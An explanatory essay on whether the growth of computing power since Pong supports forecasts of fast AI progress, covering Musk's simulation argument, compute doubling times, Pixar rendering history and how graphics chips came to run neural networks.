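# From Pong to modern graphics chips: what the growth of computing power says about AI progress

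## What is the argument from Pong, and what must be true for it to hold?

Pong is a table-tennis video game that Atari built in 1972. Its picture consisted of two rectangles, which the players moved up and down, and a dot that bounced between them. Fifty years later, a home computer can draw nearly photographic scenes many times a second as the player moves through them. Much of that change came from growth in computing power, the number of calculations a machine can do each second. Many people who expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve quickly cite the same growth as a reason, because AI programs also consist of enormous numbers of simple calculations.

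People have drawn two different conclusions from this history. Elon Musk used Pong to argue that humanity probably lives in a computer simulation. The more ordinary conclusion is that AI systems will soon become much more capable, because computing power has grown so fast for so long. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both extrapolate from decades of progress, but they rest on different premises, and they differ greatly in how long progress could be delayed before they fail.

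### What Musk said in 2016

Musk, who runs SpaceX and Tesla, made his remark on June 1, 2016 at the Code Conference, a technology-industry meeting (The Washington Times, 2016). Snopes (2017) quotes it at length. Musk said that games had meant Pong forty years earlier, but that millions of people could now play together in photo-realistic 3D scenes. (The Computer History Museum's *50 Years of Fun With Pong* dates the first prototype to 1972, 44 years before his remark.) He argued that, assuming "any rate of improvement at all", games would become indistinguishable from reality. He allowed for the rate to fall by a factor of a thousand and asked the audience to look 10,000 years ahead, a very short time in evolution. Billions of computers and set-top boxes could then run such games, so he put the odds that people today live in "base reality", the one world that isn't run on a computer, at one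 in billions. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk*, he ended by asking whether the argument had a flaw.

He did talk about AI at the same event. Gizmodo reports that he worried people might become something like house cats to a much more intelligent AI and proposed that they link their brains to computers to prevent it, but he didn't use Pong to support either point.

Musk repeated the argument in November 2025, in a podcast interview with the Indian entrepreneur Nikhil Kamath that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. This time his condition was "if that trend continues", which is a much stronger condition than any improvement at all. He also argued that AI made simulated worlds more plausible, because future games would contain characters whose conversation nobody had scripted. He still concluded that the probability of living in a simulation is "pretty high". In May 2026 he wrote that machine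 intelligence was advancing much faster than almost anyone realizes, but the post, as quoted in International Business Times' *Elon Musk Warns AI Advancing Far Faster Than Most Realize* (2026), did not mention Pong.

Better graphics alone cannot support the simulation argument. The player of a realistic game lives outside it, but the odds apply to us only if the simulated worlds contain people who have experiences of their own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states this assumption openly in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*, the 2003 paper that is the usual source of the idea. In the passage that Snopes reprints, he supposes that simulated people would be conscious if the simulation were detailed enough and a widely held position in the philosophy of mind were correct. Musk's 2016 version does not include this assumption. The talking characters of 2025 provide some support for it,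 although fluent conversation does not establish experience.

The Conversation's *Elon Musk says we’re probably living in a computer simulation* says that Bostrom drew the same conclusion as Musk, but the reprinted passage contains only a conditional claim that anyone who denies we live in a simulation is not entitled to believe that our descendants will run many simulations of their ancestors. Musk came close to this form when he added that either we will create simulations indistinguishable from reality or civilization will end. He left out the possibility that civilization survives but never bothers to build them.

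Riccardo Manzotti, a philosopher at IULM University in Milan, rejected the idea when Snopes asked him. He argued that every real simulation consists of physical things, such as colored light on a screen, and that nobody has ever perceived a purely simulated world. Snopes countered with the cognitive scientist Jim Davies's point that dreams seem real to the dreamer while they last. This dispute has no bearing on AI, because a program that finds an error in a contract has really found it, whether or not anyone could perceive a simulated world.

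### Does any rate of improvement suffice?

A quantity can improve every year without ever reaching a given level. Suppose that games must gain 2 units of realism to become indistinguishable from the world, and that they gain 1/2 a unit in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. After n years the total gain is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.999 after ten years and always less than 1. The games would get better every year but never get halfway to being indistinguishable from the world.

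Some slowing sequences do pass every target. Yearly gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up without limit, but very slowly. After 10,000 years, the total is only about 9.8 times the first year's gain. So an argument of this kind needs a premise about how much total improvement is still to come and how that compares with the distance left, because the fact that improvement is happening isn't enough to establish either.

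There is a reasonable case that graphics don't have far to go before they look real. Human eyes can make out only so much detail, and the games of 2016 may already have been most of the way there. But that is a factual claim about how much progress remains, and Musk did not argue for it.

His allowance for slower progress also weakens his argument. He offered it as a generous concession, but 10,000 years of progress at a thousandth of the 2016 speed equals only ten years at that speed, so it gives up nearly all the progress he was counting on. If the relevant hardware doubles in power every two years (a round number, chosen for the arithmetic), the 44 years from Pong to the Code Conference contain 22 doublings, a factor of about 4 million. At a thousandth of that speed, the next 10,000 years contain five doublings, a factor of 32.

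| Speed of progress over the next 10,000 years | Equivalent at the 2016 speed | Doublings | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10,000 years | 5,000 | about 10¹⁵⁰⁵ |
| 10 times slower | 1,000 years | 500 | about 10¹⁵⁰ |
| 100 times slower | 100 years | 50 | about 10¹⁵ |
| 1,000 times slower | 10 years | 5 | 32 |

The top two rows are physically absurd, since the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Growth at anything like the recent rate must stop long before 10,000 years have passed. Growth a hundred times slower would still give a factor of 10¹⁵, which seems like plenty for better graphics. If growth were a thousand times slower, 10,000 years would bring only as much progress as ten years at the recent rate, so the conclusion would hold only if the games of 2016 were already that close to being indistinguishable from reality. In November 2025, more than nine years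 later, Musk still spoke of indistinguishable games in the future tense. This is weak evidence that the 2016 games weren't that close, because graphics may have improved more slowly after 2016 than before.

The argument about AI cannot rely on 10,000 years of progress, because a forecast of fast progress covers only the next several years or perhaps decades. Over such a period, a thousandfold slowdown would be hard to distinguish from no progress at all.

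### The version about AI

Nobody appears to have argued in print, in so many words, from Pong or from game graphics to fast progress in AI. The nearest match is a talk by Jack McCauley, who designed most of the hardware for the game Guitar Hero. McCauley, in *Video games and the rise of AI*, sets out to link the history of games with the evolution of AI, which is a looser aim. The AI version is therefore a reconstruction. It joins the history that starts with Pong to claims that AI researchers have made about *compute*, their word for the amount of calculation that a task uses, or for the capacity to do it:

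1. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades.
2. This growth will continue for as long as the forecast requires.
3. AI systems can make use of the additional compute.
4. More compute makes AI systems more capable.
5. The capabilities that matter lie within the range of compute that the trend will reach.

If all five hold, AI systems will acquire those capabilities within the period of the forecast.

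The best-known statement of much of this argument is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton claims that general methods that exploit computation have been the most effective by a large margin across 70 years of AI research. He names the exponentially falling cost of computation as the ultimate reason. He also explains why researchers keep missing this lesson. The available compute hardly changes within a single project, so researchers benefit from building human knowledge into the program. Over a slightly longer time, far more compute becomes available and general methods do better. Sutton's claims support the first premise, the third and, in a comparative form, the fourth. They do not support the fifth, because they concern which kind of method researchers should choose, and one can accept them without any view on how capable the best method will be in 2035.

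### How to measure the growth

The first two premises concern the rate of growth in computing power. Engineers count calculations in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does each second. The chips that matter most here are *graphics processing units* (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and were first built to draw images. *Diminishing Returns in Machine Learning Part 1* contrasts them with the central processing unit of an ordinary computer, which can do little in parallel, and describes successive kinds of AI hardware as increasingly efficient ways to multiply many numbers at once.

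The first premise is about *price-performance*, which is computing speed per dollar of purchase price, adjusted for inflation. People often cite *Moore's law* instead, which is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubled about every two years. More transistors usually meant more speed for the money, but the law itself covers only the number of transistors. Sutton recognizes this distinction and appeals to a generalization of Moore's law about cost.

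The *doubling time* is how long a steadily growing quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T years, the quantity grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year. A two-year doubling time gives a yearly factor of 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, which is growth of 41 percent a year. Because growth compounds, 50 percent a year would multiply the quantity by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 in two years, which is more than double. To calculate the doubling time from the yearly factor, divide ln 2 by the natural logarithm of that factor. For example, a quantity growing 30 percent a year doubles about every 2.6 years. Growing by an *order of magnitude*, a factor of ten, always takes about 3.3 doubling times.

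| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor per ten years | Time for one order of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5 | about 42 billion | 11 months |
| 1 year | 2 | 1,024 | 3.3 years |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 32 | 6.6 years |
| 3 years | 1.26 | 10 | 10 years |
| 2,000 years | 1.0003 | 1.003 | 6,600 years |

Small differences in the first column produce very large differences in the third. If a forecaster assumes that compute doubles every year when it actually doubles every three years, they will overstate the compute available after a decade about a hundredfold. The last row applies Musk's concession by making a two-year doubling time a thousand times longer.

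### Speed, price and total compute

A growth rate also has to refer to a particular quantity, and discussions of AI hardware switch between three quantities: the speed of one chip, the speed a dollar buys, and the total compute someone uses for a task. These can change quite independently of one another.

Some invented round numbers show how. Suppose that a chip does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and costs $10,000, and that its successor does 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and costs $40,000. The speed of one chip has quadrupled. Price-performance has not moved at all, since a dollar buys 10¹⁰ FLOP/s in either case. Now suppose that a company buys 1,000 of the older chips for $10 million and runs them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, to build one AI model. Chips seldom reach their full rated speed in practice, so say that they average 40 percent of it. The total comes to 1,000 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 million × 0.4, or about 3.5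 × 10²³ FLOP. If a rival spends $100 million on the same chips and runs them for equally long, its total is ten times larger, although the chips are no faster and no cheaper. In general:

total compute = dollars spent on chips × FLOP/s per dollar × seconds of use × share of full speed achieved

The growth since Pong, in the sense of the first premise, is growth in the second term only.

The distinction matters because the steepest trend in this field is in total compute. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold rise. That is growth by a factor of 11.5 a year. If price-performance was doubling every two years, it accounted for a factor of 1.4, and the remaining factor of about 8 had to come from larger purchases, longer runs and better use of the chips. Purchases can grow much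 faster than technology improves for a while, but budgets eventually limit them. OpenAI estimated that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware and took this as a sign that absolute limits were far off. If spending on a project started at $1 million and grew by a factor of 8 a year, it would reach a trillion dollars in under seven years.

The second premise, that growth will continue, is therefore two claims. Continued growth in price-performance depends on engineering, while continued growth in total compute also depends on how much companies will pay, and we can learn little about that from the decades since Pong. OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that its trend would stop in the short term, but conceded that past trends cannot show how long growth will last. Ryan Carey, who examined the same trend for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the timing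 of AI progress, concluded that it could continue for between 3.5 and 10 years.

### From compute to capability

There is broadly good evidence that recent AI systems can use more compute and improve when they get it. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models (AI systems that learn to produce text) over the previous decade to increases in scale, which leaves about a third to other factors. Time's *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* lists data and algorithms alongside compute as drivers of capability, and more compute may do little for a system that has run out of useful data.

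How capability grows with compute matters as much as whether it does. If every tenfold increase in compute adds the same fixed amount to some measure of capability, then capability grows only linearly when compute grows exponentially, and it slows if the growth of compute slows. If each tenfold increase instead adds half as much as the one before, the gains shrink like the earlier series 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, and no amount of compute will take the system past a fixed ceiling. In both cases more compute always brings more capability, as the fourth premise requires, but only the fifth premise rules out a ceiling that is too low.

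The fifth premise is also where graphics and AI differ most. A game designer knows what the target looks like and can compare the screen with the view from the window. AI has no such reference, so an argument from compute needs an independent estimate of how much would be enough. Carey calculated that by the time the trend of 2012 to 2018 ended, the largest experiment would use between 10⁷ and 5 × 10¹³ petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s kept up for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the range runs from roughly 10²⁷ to 4 × 10³³ FLOP. It spans a factor of 5 million because the end date of the trend was uncertain by six and a half years. A capability that takes 10³⁰ FLOP might or might not be within reach by then.

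*Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, AI Impacts' reply to OpenAI's analysis, cautions against reading the trend as evidence that dramatically more capable systems will come soon. The growth could even be evidence against this, because if the advances of 2012 to 2018 took a 300,000-fold rise in compute, the next advances of similar size may take a similar rise, which would be far harder to pay for. According to AI Impacts, the optimistic case would start by estimating the computing power a system needs to match the functions of a human brain, and would then have to show that the trend will reach that level soon. AI Impacts doubts that anyone can make every step of such a case compelling at once.

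Even if each of the five premises is 80 percent likely to be true, the probability that all five are true is only about 33 percent if they are independent. The joint probability should be somewhat higher because the premises are related. For example, evidence that compute has brought large gains so far also makes it more likely that the important capabilities are within reach. If any of the premises is false, AI could still progress quickly, because better algorithms could bring fast progress on hardware that barely improves.

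Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* quantifies an argument similar to the five premises. It combines an estimate of the compute required for transformative AI (AI with dramatic effects on science and economic growth) with projections of algorithmic progress, investment, and the availability and cost of compute. From these it calculates the probability that the requirement will have been met by each future year. With the default settings, which are calibrated on historical estimates, the model gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050. The authors call this an extrapolation and say their own overall judgment of the date may differ. Two of the four inputs, algorithmic progress and investment, have no counterpart in the story of Pong, and the compute requirement can't be estimated from price trends.

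## How far has graphics hardware come since Pong, and what did the gains buy?

Pong had no processor and ran no program, so it has no speed in FLOP/s to compare with a modern graphics chip's. Tom's Hardware describes it as a machine built from dedicated circuits, with separate ones for the video signal, the paddles, collisions and the score. Anyone who wants a ratio "since Pong" has to choose a different starting point or a different measure, and the answer depends heavily on that choice.

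### How Pong drew its picture

A 1972 television drew its picture with a beam that swept across the screen line by line, from top to bottom, 60 times a second. The beam lit the screen wherever the incoming signal was high. Pong's circuits drew the game by raising the signal at the right moments, without storing a picture.

Holden's *Atari Pong E Circuit Analysis & Lawn Tennis* traces how its 66 chips did this. A clock gave about 7.16 million pulses a second. One counter counted the pulses and restarted after 455, the time the beam took to cover one line. Another counted the lines and restarted after 262, which happened about 60 times a second (7.16 million ÷ 455 ÷ 262). Together the two counts gave the beam's position. To draw the net, the circuit raised the signal for a single pulse about halfway along the line. To draw a bat, it waited for a time that the player set by turning a knob, then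 raised the signal at a fixed place on each of the next 15 lines. A longer wait put the bat lower on the screen.

Pong moved the ball without calculating its position. The ball had its own pair of counters, which ran alongside the first pair. When the ball's vertical counter also restarted after 262 lines, the ball appeared at the same height in every picture. When it restarted after 261, the ball appeared one line higher each time, so it moved up the screen at 60 lines a second.

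When the signals for a bat and the ball were high at the same time, the circuit registered a hit. It recorded which part of the bat the beam was drawing as a small number, and an adder chip added 6 or 7 to that number to set the ball's new vertical speed. A ball that hit the middle of the bat left horizontally, and one that hit near the end left at a steep angle. Holden counts 42 possible motions, from seven vertical speeds, three horizontal speeds and two horizontal directions.

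That addition is the closest Pong came to arithmetic, and it used whole numbers only a few bits long. A class at Columbia University (2013) teaches part of the ball's control circuit as a table with three inputs and two outputs, each either 0 or 1. None of these operations is a FLOP, which needs numbers with a fractional part.

### What to compare instead

People often fill the gap by choosing a doubling time and compounding it from 1972. Over the 54 years to 2026, plausible choices give very different answers:

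| Assumed doubling time | Doublings from 1972 to 2026 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 21.6 | about 3 million |
| 2 years | 27 | about 130 million |
| 1.7 years | 31.8 | about 3.6 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 1,100, although their doubling times differ by less than ten months. Anyone who says that computers are a billion times more powerful than in the days of Pong is in effect assuming a doubling time of 1.8 years. That rate may be right for some quantity, but the story of Pong doesn't provide evidence for it.

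A better baseline for FLOP/s is a real computer of the same period. According to the textbook Physically Based Rendering, a computer that could do a million FLOP/s cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in the 1970s. Computers were then far too expensive to put in a cheap arcade machine like Pong.

Counting pixels, the dots that make up a digital picture, allows a direct comparison between Pong and later hardware. Pong's clock divided the screen into similar positions. Excluding the pulses and lines during which the beam was off the visible screen, there were 374 positions on each of 246 lines, or about 92,000 in total. *Pixel-powered Polygons Boil Frogs* (2020), a review from the professional computer graphics society ACM SIGGRAPH, gives typical or leading screen sizes for later years. The rates below all assume 60 pictures a second.

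| Period | Screen | Pixels | Pixels per second | Multiple of Pong | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Pong | 92,000 | 5.5 million | 1 | Holden |
| Before 2000 | 640 × 480 | 307,000 | 18 million | 3 | ACM SIGGRAPH |
| 2000 | 1024 × 768 | 786,000 | 47 million | 9 | ACM SIGGRAPH |
| 2010 | 1920 × 1080 (HD) | 2.1 million | 124 million | 23 | ACM SIGGRAPH |
| 2015 | 3840 × 2160 (4K) | 8.3 million | 498 million | 90 | ACM SIGGRAPH |
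| 2020 | 7680 × 4320 (8K) | 33 million | 2 billion | 361 | ACM SIGGRAPH |

A 361-fold rise in 48 years is a doubling every 5.7 years, far slower than any rate in the previous table. Even if hardware speed had doubled only every 2.5 years, it would have grown about 600,000-fold by 2020, enough to draw the extra pixels and do about 1,700 times as much work on each one. So most of the growth must have gone into computing the color of each pixel.

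An experiment from 1986 shows how much that work can vary. The computer scientist James Kajiya made a 256-by-256-pixel picture of two spheres by simulating the path of light through the scene. Physically Based Rendering reports that it took seven hours on an IBM computer that had sold for roughly $280,000. That is 2.6 pixels a second, about two million times slower than Pong. Kajiya's computer was more powerful than Pong's hardware, but it had to do a long calculation for each pixel, while Pong needed almost no calculation.

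Counting triangles per second has a similar problem, because Pong drew no triangles. The measure can only start with the three-dimensional games of later decades, which build their surfaces from polygons, usually triangles. A 2020 GPU could draw billions of triangles a second, according to ACM SIGGRAPH.

### Why equal multiples look smaller and smaller

Lara Croft, the heroine of the *Tomb Raider* games, was made of 230 polygons in 1996 and more than 50,000 in 2018, according to ACM SIGGRAPH. That is at least a 217-fold increase, or a doubling every 2.8 years. Most of the new polygons went into her head. SIGGRAPH warns that people have often misquoted the figures for her hair.

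The first polygons matter most because a few short straight edges soon look like a curve. If the outline of a round head with a radius of 100 pixels is drawn with n equal edges, the largest gap between the true circle and the edges is 100 × (1 − cos(180°/n)) pixels. With 12 edges the gap is 3.4 pixels, which is easy to see. If the polygon count then grows 217-fold and the extra polygons are spread evenly, the number of edges along any outline grows by only the square root of 217, because polygons cover a surface in two directions.

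| Polygons in the figure | Edges around the head | Largest gap, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | 12 | 3.4 |
| 3,400 | 46 | 0.23 |
| 50,000 | 177 | 0.016 |

Both steps multiply the polygons by about 15. The first removes more than three pixels of error and the second removes about a fifth of a pixel, which hardly anyone would notice. Another 217-fold increase would give her nearly 11 million polygons, more than the number of pixels on a 4K screen. Real characters benefit more from extra polygons than a circle does, because faces and hair have fine detail, but they reach the same limit a little later.

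The computation needed for realistic light grows in much the same way. *Path tracing*, the method Kajiya introduced, follows sample rays from the eye through a pixel into the scene. At each surface a ray hits, the program adds the light arriving directly from the lamps, then sends a new ray in a partly random direction to find light arriving from other surfaces. It averages the samples to get the pixel's color. With few samples, the average varies randomly from pixel to pixel, so the picture looks grainy.

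The error of such an average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the error takes four times as many samples (*Monte Carlo Integration*, in Physically Based Rendering). *The Path to Path-Traced Movies* (Christensen and Jarosz, 2016) shows one scene at 1, 16 and 256 samples per pixel. If the noise at one sample is 100, it should be 25 at 16 samples and about 6 at 256. The first sixteenfold increase removes 75 units of noise and the second removes about 19. If hardware speed doubles every two years, each increase takes eight years.

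Whether the returns diminish depends on what one measures. Each sixteenfold increase in computing power removes three-quarters of the remaining noise, so the relative improvement stays constant. But the visible improvement shrinks, until the viewer can no longer see the grain.

### Blinn's law

Jim Blinn, a pioneer of computer graphics, observed in the 1980s that faster computers don't make animated films much quicker to produce: "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." *Rendering* is the calculation that turns a description of a scene into a finished picture. Physically Based Rendering attributes the constant time to the film schedule. A studio's deadline, number of frames and number of machines limit how long it can spend on each frame. Artists will use all of that time as long as they want pictures that would take even longer to render.

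The films of Pixar, the studio that made *Toy Story*, allow a rough test. In *toy story* (1995), the mailing-list user amp reposted a press release from Sun Microsystems, which supplied the film's computers. Sun reported 800,000 computer hours for 114,000 frames, an average of seven hours each. The averages for later films come from D23 (Disney's own fan site), the textbook chapter *The Future* and GamesBeat's *Here’s how Pixar animated Monsters University*. SlashFilm's *Elemental Required The Most Computer Power Pixar Has Ever Used* adds the number of processor cores (parts of a chip that each run their own calculations) for the first and last films in the table.

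| Film | Hours per frame | Processor cores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toy Story* (1995) | about 7 | 294 | amp; SlashFilm |
| *Cars* (2006) | 17 | not given | D23 |
| *Ratatouille* (2007) | 6.5 | about 3,100 | *The Future* |
| *Monsters University* (2013) | 29 | more than 24,000 | GamesBeat |
| *Elemental* (2023) | not given | more than 150,000 | SlashFilm |

The hours are not very precise. Sun's release also puts the whole of *Toy Story* at 43 years on a single-processor computer, although 800,000 hours is 91 years. TechRadar's *25 years of magic* reports up to 30 hours for a frame, while Sun's release gives a maximum of 13. It's also often unclear whether an hour refers to a whole machine or one core. Creative Bloq's *8 mind-boggling facts about the making of Toy Story 4* reports that the film's most compute-intensive frame, half filled by a chandelier, took about 325 hours on four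 cores, or 1,300 core-hours.

These uncertainties are a factor of a few, which is small compared with the growth in hardware. Den of Geek's *The CGI achievements of Pixar* puts the computing power behind *Cars* at 1,000 times that of the systems that rendered *Toy Story*. Sun reported 800,000 machine-hours of rendering for *Toy Story*, or about 6,800 hours of continuous work for its 117 machines. A system 1,000 times as powerful could have done the same job in about seven hours, but Pixar instead spent an average of 17 hours on each frame of *Cars*.

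Rendering time rose about fourfold between 1995 and 2013. Pixar also bought far more hardware, with the number of cores growing 510-fold from *Toy Story* to *Elemental*. Fortune (2015) reports a similar climb, from around 3,000 processors in the mid-2000s to around 20,000 for *Monsters University* and *Inside Out*. Rendering time was therefore not strictly constant, but Blinn's law is right that faster machines did not bring it down.

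Artists used the gains to make scenes more complicated and lighting more accurate. The first *Toy Story* had 366 objects, the second had 1,200 models and the third had 3,000, according to the Computer Graphics World article "Toy Story". *Cars* took a long time because it was the first film in which Pixar used ray tracing extensively, to get the reflections on the painted metal right.

Some gains do save artists time, an exception that Blinn's sentence leaves out. Enderton and Wexler (2011), two researchers at the chip company Nvidia, argue that modest speed-ups are used up on more complex scenes, but that a speed-up large enough to change how an artist works can bring a lasting improvement. For example, an artist who immediately sees the effect of moving a lamp can try many positions, which isn't practical if each attempt takes until the next morning.

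People disagree about whether the demand has an end. ACM SIGGRAPH's *Do We Have Enough Shaders?* recounts that Blinn, asked whether his law had a limit, said that of course it did, "but you and I won’t find it." Tim Sweeney, who runs the game company Epic Games, said that many aspects of rendering are still limited by the speed of shaders (the small programs that compute the look of surfaces, or the chip units that run them). The industry analyst Jon Peddie, who used to say that in computer graphics too much is not enough, now suggests that there may be enough.

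### Better pictures from fewer calculations

*The Future* compares the average frame of *Ratatouille*, which took 6.5 hours to render, with the 30 frames a second that an interactive program has to draw. The gap is a factor of about 700,000, or 19.4 doublings. At one doubling every two years, faster hardware alone would take 39 years to close it, or until 2046 counting from the film's release in 2007. Games have come much closer to film than this would suggest because programmers found ways to skip most of the calculation.

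One of the oldest shortcuts is precomputed, or *baked*, lighting. The program calculates once how light falls on a surface that won't change, stores the result as an image and reuses it whenever that surface appears. Baking fails if the lamps move and can look wrong if the camera moves.

Film studios also use it when they have to. Renee Tam of Pixar said in Foundry's *One billion assets* that the towers in *Coco* (2017) at first took 1,000 hours a frame to render. Fixing a few bugs cut this to 450 hours. Baking the light on distant towers from a single viewpoint looked false when the camera moved, so Tam had each tower baked from viewpoints 20 degrees apart in every direction. This and more bug fixes cut the time to 55 hours. The 18-fold speedup equals more than eight years of hardware progress if hardware speed doubles every two years.

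Better sampling helps in a different way, by sending more of a program's rays toward the places that contribute most light, such as lamps. In Wits University's *The law that sets the price of ray tracing*, a course page with an interactive demonstration, this often cuts the error about tenfold at the same number of samples. Getting the same improvement from more samples alone would take 100 times as many, or about 13 years of progress if computing power doubles every two years. With either method, halving the remaining error still takes four times as many samples.

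With *denoising*, the renderer stops sampling early and then cleans up the picture. A denoiser uses the surrounding pixels to estimate what each grainy patch would have looked like with more samples. A crew member on *Toy Story 4* told Creative Bloq, in *Behind the scenes of Toy Story 4*, that one denoiser cut the film's rendering times by about a third to a half.

Neural upscaling takes this further. The game draws a smaller picture, and a neural network, a program that has learned from many example images, predicts the larger one. Nvidia's DLSS is the best-known example. If the game draws at 1920 × 1080 and the network enlarges the result to 4K, the game calculates only a quarter of the pixels on the screen. The network also takes some computing, so the total work falls by less than three-quarters, and it can get details wrong because it predicts detail the game never drew. Upscaling also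 makes pixels per second a poor measure of hardware, since the game may have drawn far fewer pixels than the screen shows.

At Pixar in 2026, new software has brought larger gains than a new generation of chips with the same number of cores. *Toy Story 5* was the first feature film for which Pixar made final frames with RenderMan XPU, a renderer that can use ordinary processors and GPUs together. AMD's *From Independent Artist to Production Scale* (2026) gives Pixar's results for one sequence of the film. The new renderer was up to twice as fast as the old one on ordinary processors, and up to four times as fast with a GPU added. Moving to the next generation of AMD processors, with the same number of cores, added up to 22 percent. AMD sells these processors and has not verified Pixar's figures. The 22 percent also leaves out the newer chips' main advantage, their larger number of cores.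 Each artist at Pixar gets 47 cores on the newer machines and 31 on the older ones. With the extra cores included, the newer hardware may give an artist up to 1.85 times the speed.

Interactive work has gained the most. Dylan Sisson of Pixar's RenderMan team said in VFX Voice's *Toy Story 5 Embraces the Progression of Time and Technology* (2026) that he had seen full frames render nine times faster with a GPU and a processor together, although he admitted that people are often vague about such figures. Tam said that artists could see full frames almost in real time once a shot was in memory. This looks like the kind of change that Enderton and Wexler expected to last. But *Toy Story 5* also has 50 Buzz Lightyears riding 50 toy horses, and the first shots with all 100 characters crashed both the software and the computers, so Blinn's law still seems to hold.

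### A known target and a limited eye

Graphics has an unusual advantage, which is that physics defines the right answer. Kajiya's equation of 1986 sets it out:

light leaving a point toward the eye = light the point emits + the sum, over all directions, of (light arriving from that direction × the share the surface sends toward the eye)

The share depends on the material and the angle at which the light arrives. The arriving light came from another point, where the same equation applies, so path tracing has to follow rays from surface to surface. For a given description of a scene, more samples bring the picture closer to the exact solution, and mathematicians can prove how quickly.

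Even so, the equation does not determine what makes a picture good. The new renderer made a dog-shaped pillow in *Toy Story 5* brighter than before, because the old renderer had left tiny holes in the pillow's surface that let the dark inside show through. The brighter pillow was accurate, but Pixar adjusted the lighting to get back the look it had already approved.

The eye limits how much detail is worth displaying. Normal (20/20) vision can separate details about a sixtieth of a degree apart. A screen that fills 60 degrees of a person's view therefore needs about 3,600 pixels across, and a 4K screen has 3,840. An 8K screen has four times as many pixels, but most viewers would see little difference at the same size and distance.

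AI only partly shares the first of these features. Some tasks have a check nearly as firm as Kajiya's equation, such as whether a mathematical proof is valid or whether a program passes its tests. Medical decisions and research plans often have no such check, or it comes years later. Mathematicians have derived from first principles how fast path tracing improves with more compute, but nobody has done this for AI systems, so researchers have to measure the improvement.

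AI developers have used their budgets much as film studios have. The rise in training compute that OpenAI measured means they used cheaper computing to build larger systems instead of building the old ones for less.

The comparison between graphics and AI is most misleading when it relies on the limits of the human eye. Some uses of AI have a similar limit, since a spelling checker that makes no mistakes has no room to improve. But errors too small to see in a picture can ruin a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake spoils it, and mistakes are independent. A system that fails at 4 percent of steps completes the task 1.7 percent of the time. Cutting the failure rate by three-quarters, to 1 percent, raises this to 37 percent, and cutting it by three-quarters again, to 0.25 percent, raises it to 78 percent. The second cut removes only a quarter as many mistakes as the first but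 adds more completed tasks. The differences would be less stark for real systems, which can notice and repair some of their mistakes, and the example doesn't show whether more compute reduces errors at anything like this rate.

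## How did chips built for games come to run AI?

Graphics chips can run AI because drawing a scene and running a neural network both rely on multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Chipmakers spent years making this operation fast for games before many AI researchers began using the chips. AI has since become a far bigger business for chipmakers than games.

### The same arithmetic for two purposes

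Suppose that a game has to turn an object by about 37 degrees, and that one corner of the object lies 10 units to the right of the center and 5 units above it. The matrix for this turn holds four numbers, which come from the cosine (0.8) and sine (0.6) of the angle. The program multiplies the corner's position by them and adds:

new horizontal position = 0.8 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 5

new vertical position = 0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10

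An artificial neuron does the same kind of sum. It multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, a number that training has adjusted to reduce the network's errors on examples, and adds the results. Suppose that a layer of two neurons receives the brightness of two pixels, again 10 and 5:

first neuron = 0.3 × 10 − 0.8 × 5 = −1

second neuron = 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8

The network then applies a simple rule to each result. A common rule replaces negative numbers with zero, so this layer passes 0 and 8 to the next one. Without such a rule, any stack of layers could be replaced by a single matrix multiplication.

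The turn and the layer each take four multiplications and two additions, or 6 FLOP, and the same circuits can do both. Each produces two results that don't depend on each other, so a chip can calculate them at the same time. Turning a character with thousands of corners repeats the calculation thousands of times with the same matrix, and a network processing a batch of images repeats its calculations for every image with the same weights.

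An ordinary processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this work. Most programs are long chains of different steps, so a CPU uses much of its area to store recent data and control which step comes next. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) explain that a GPU uses many more of its transistors for arithmetic, but handles fewer kinds of instructions and memory access well.

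The two uses differ in the size of the matrices. 3D graphics mostly needs matrices of 16 numbers, which easily fit on the chip. A layer of a neural network can have millions of weights, which the chip has to fetch from memory. The difference mattered little at first, but it later led Nvidia to build different chips for AI.

### From fixed circuits to CUDA

The consumer graphics cards of the 1990s had circuits for a fixed list of operations, such as filling a triangle with color or stretching an image over it. Programmers could choose the settings but could not run their own programs on the cards, so the cards were no use for neural networks.

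In the early 2000s chipmakers made parts of the graphics card programmable. To create new visual effects, game developers could now write *vertex shaders*, which moved the corners of triangles, and *pixel shaders*, which calculated colors. Researchers could use shaders for other calculations if they expressed the problem in terms of drawing a picture. A researcher might store the weights of a neural network as an image, write a pixel shader that multiplied and added them, tell the card to draw a rectangle, and read the answer from the colors. Researchers had run small neural networks this way by 2005, with modest speed-ups. Until 2007, translating the problem into graphics was the only way to program a GPU, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010).

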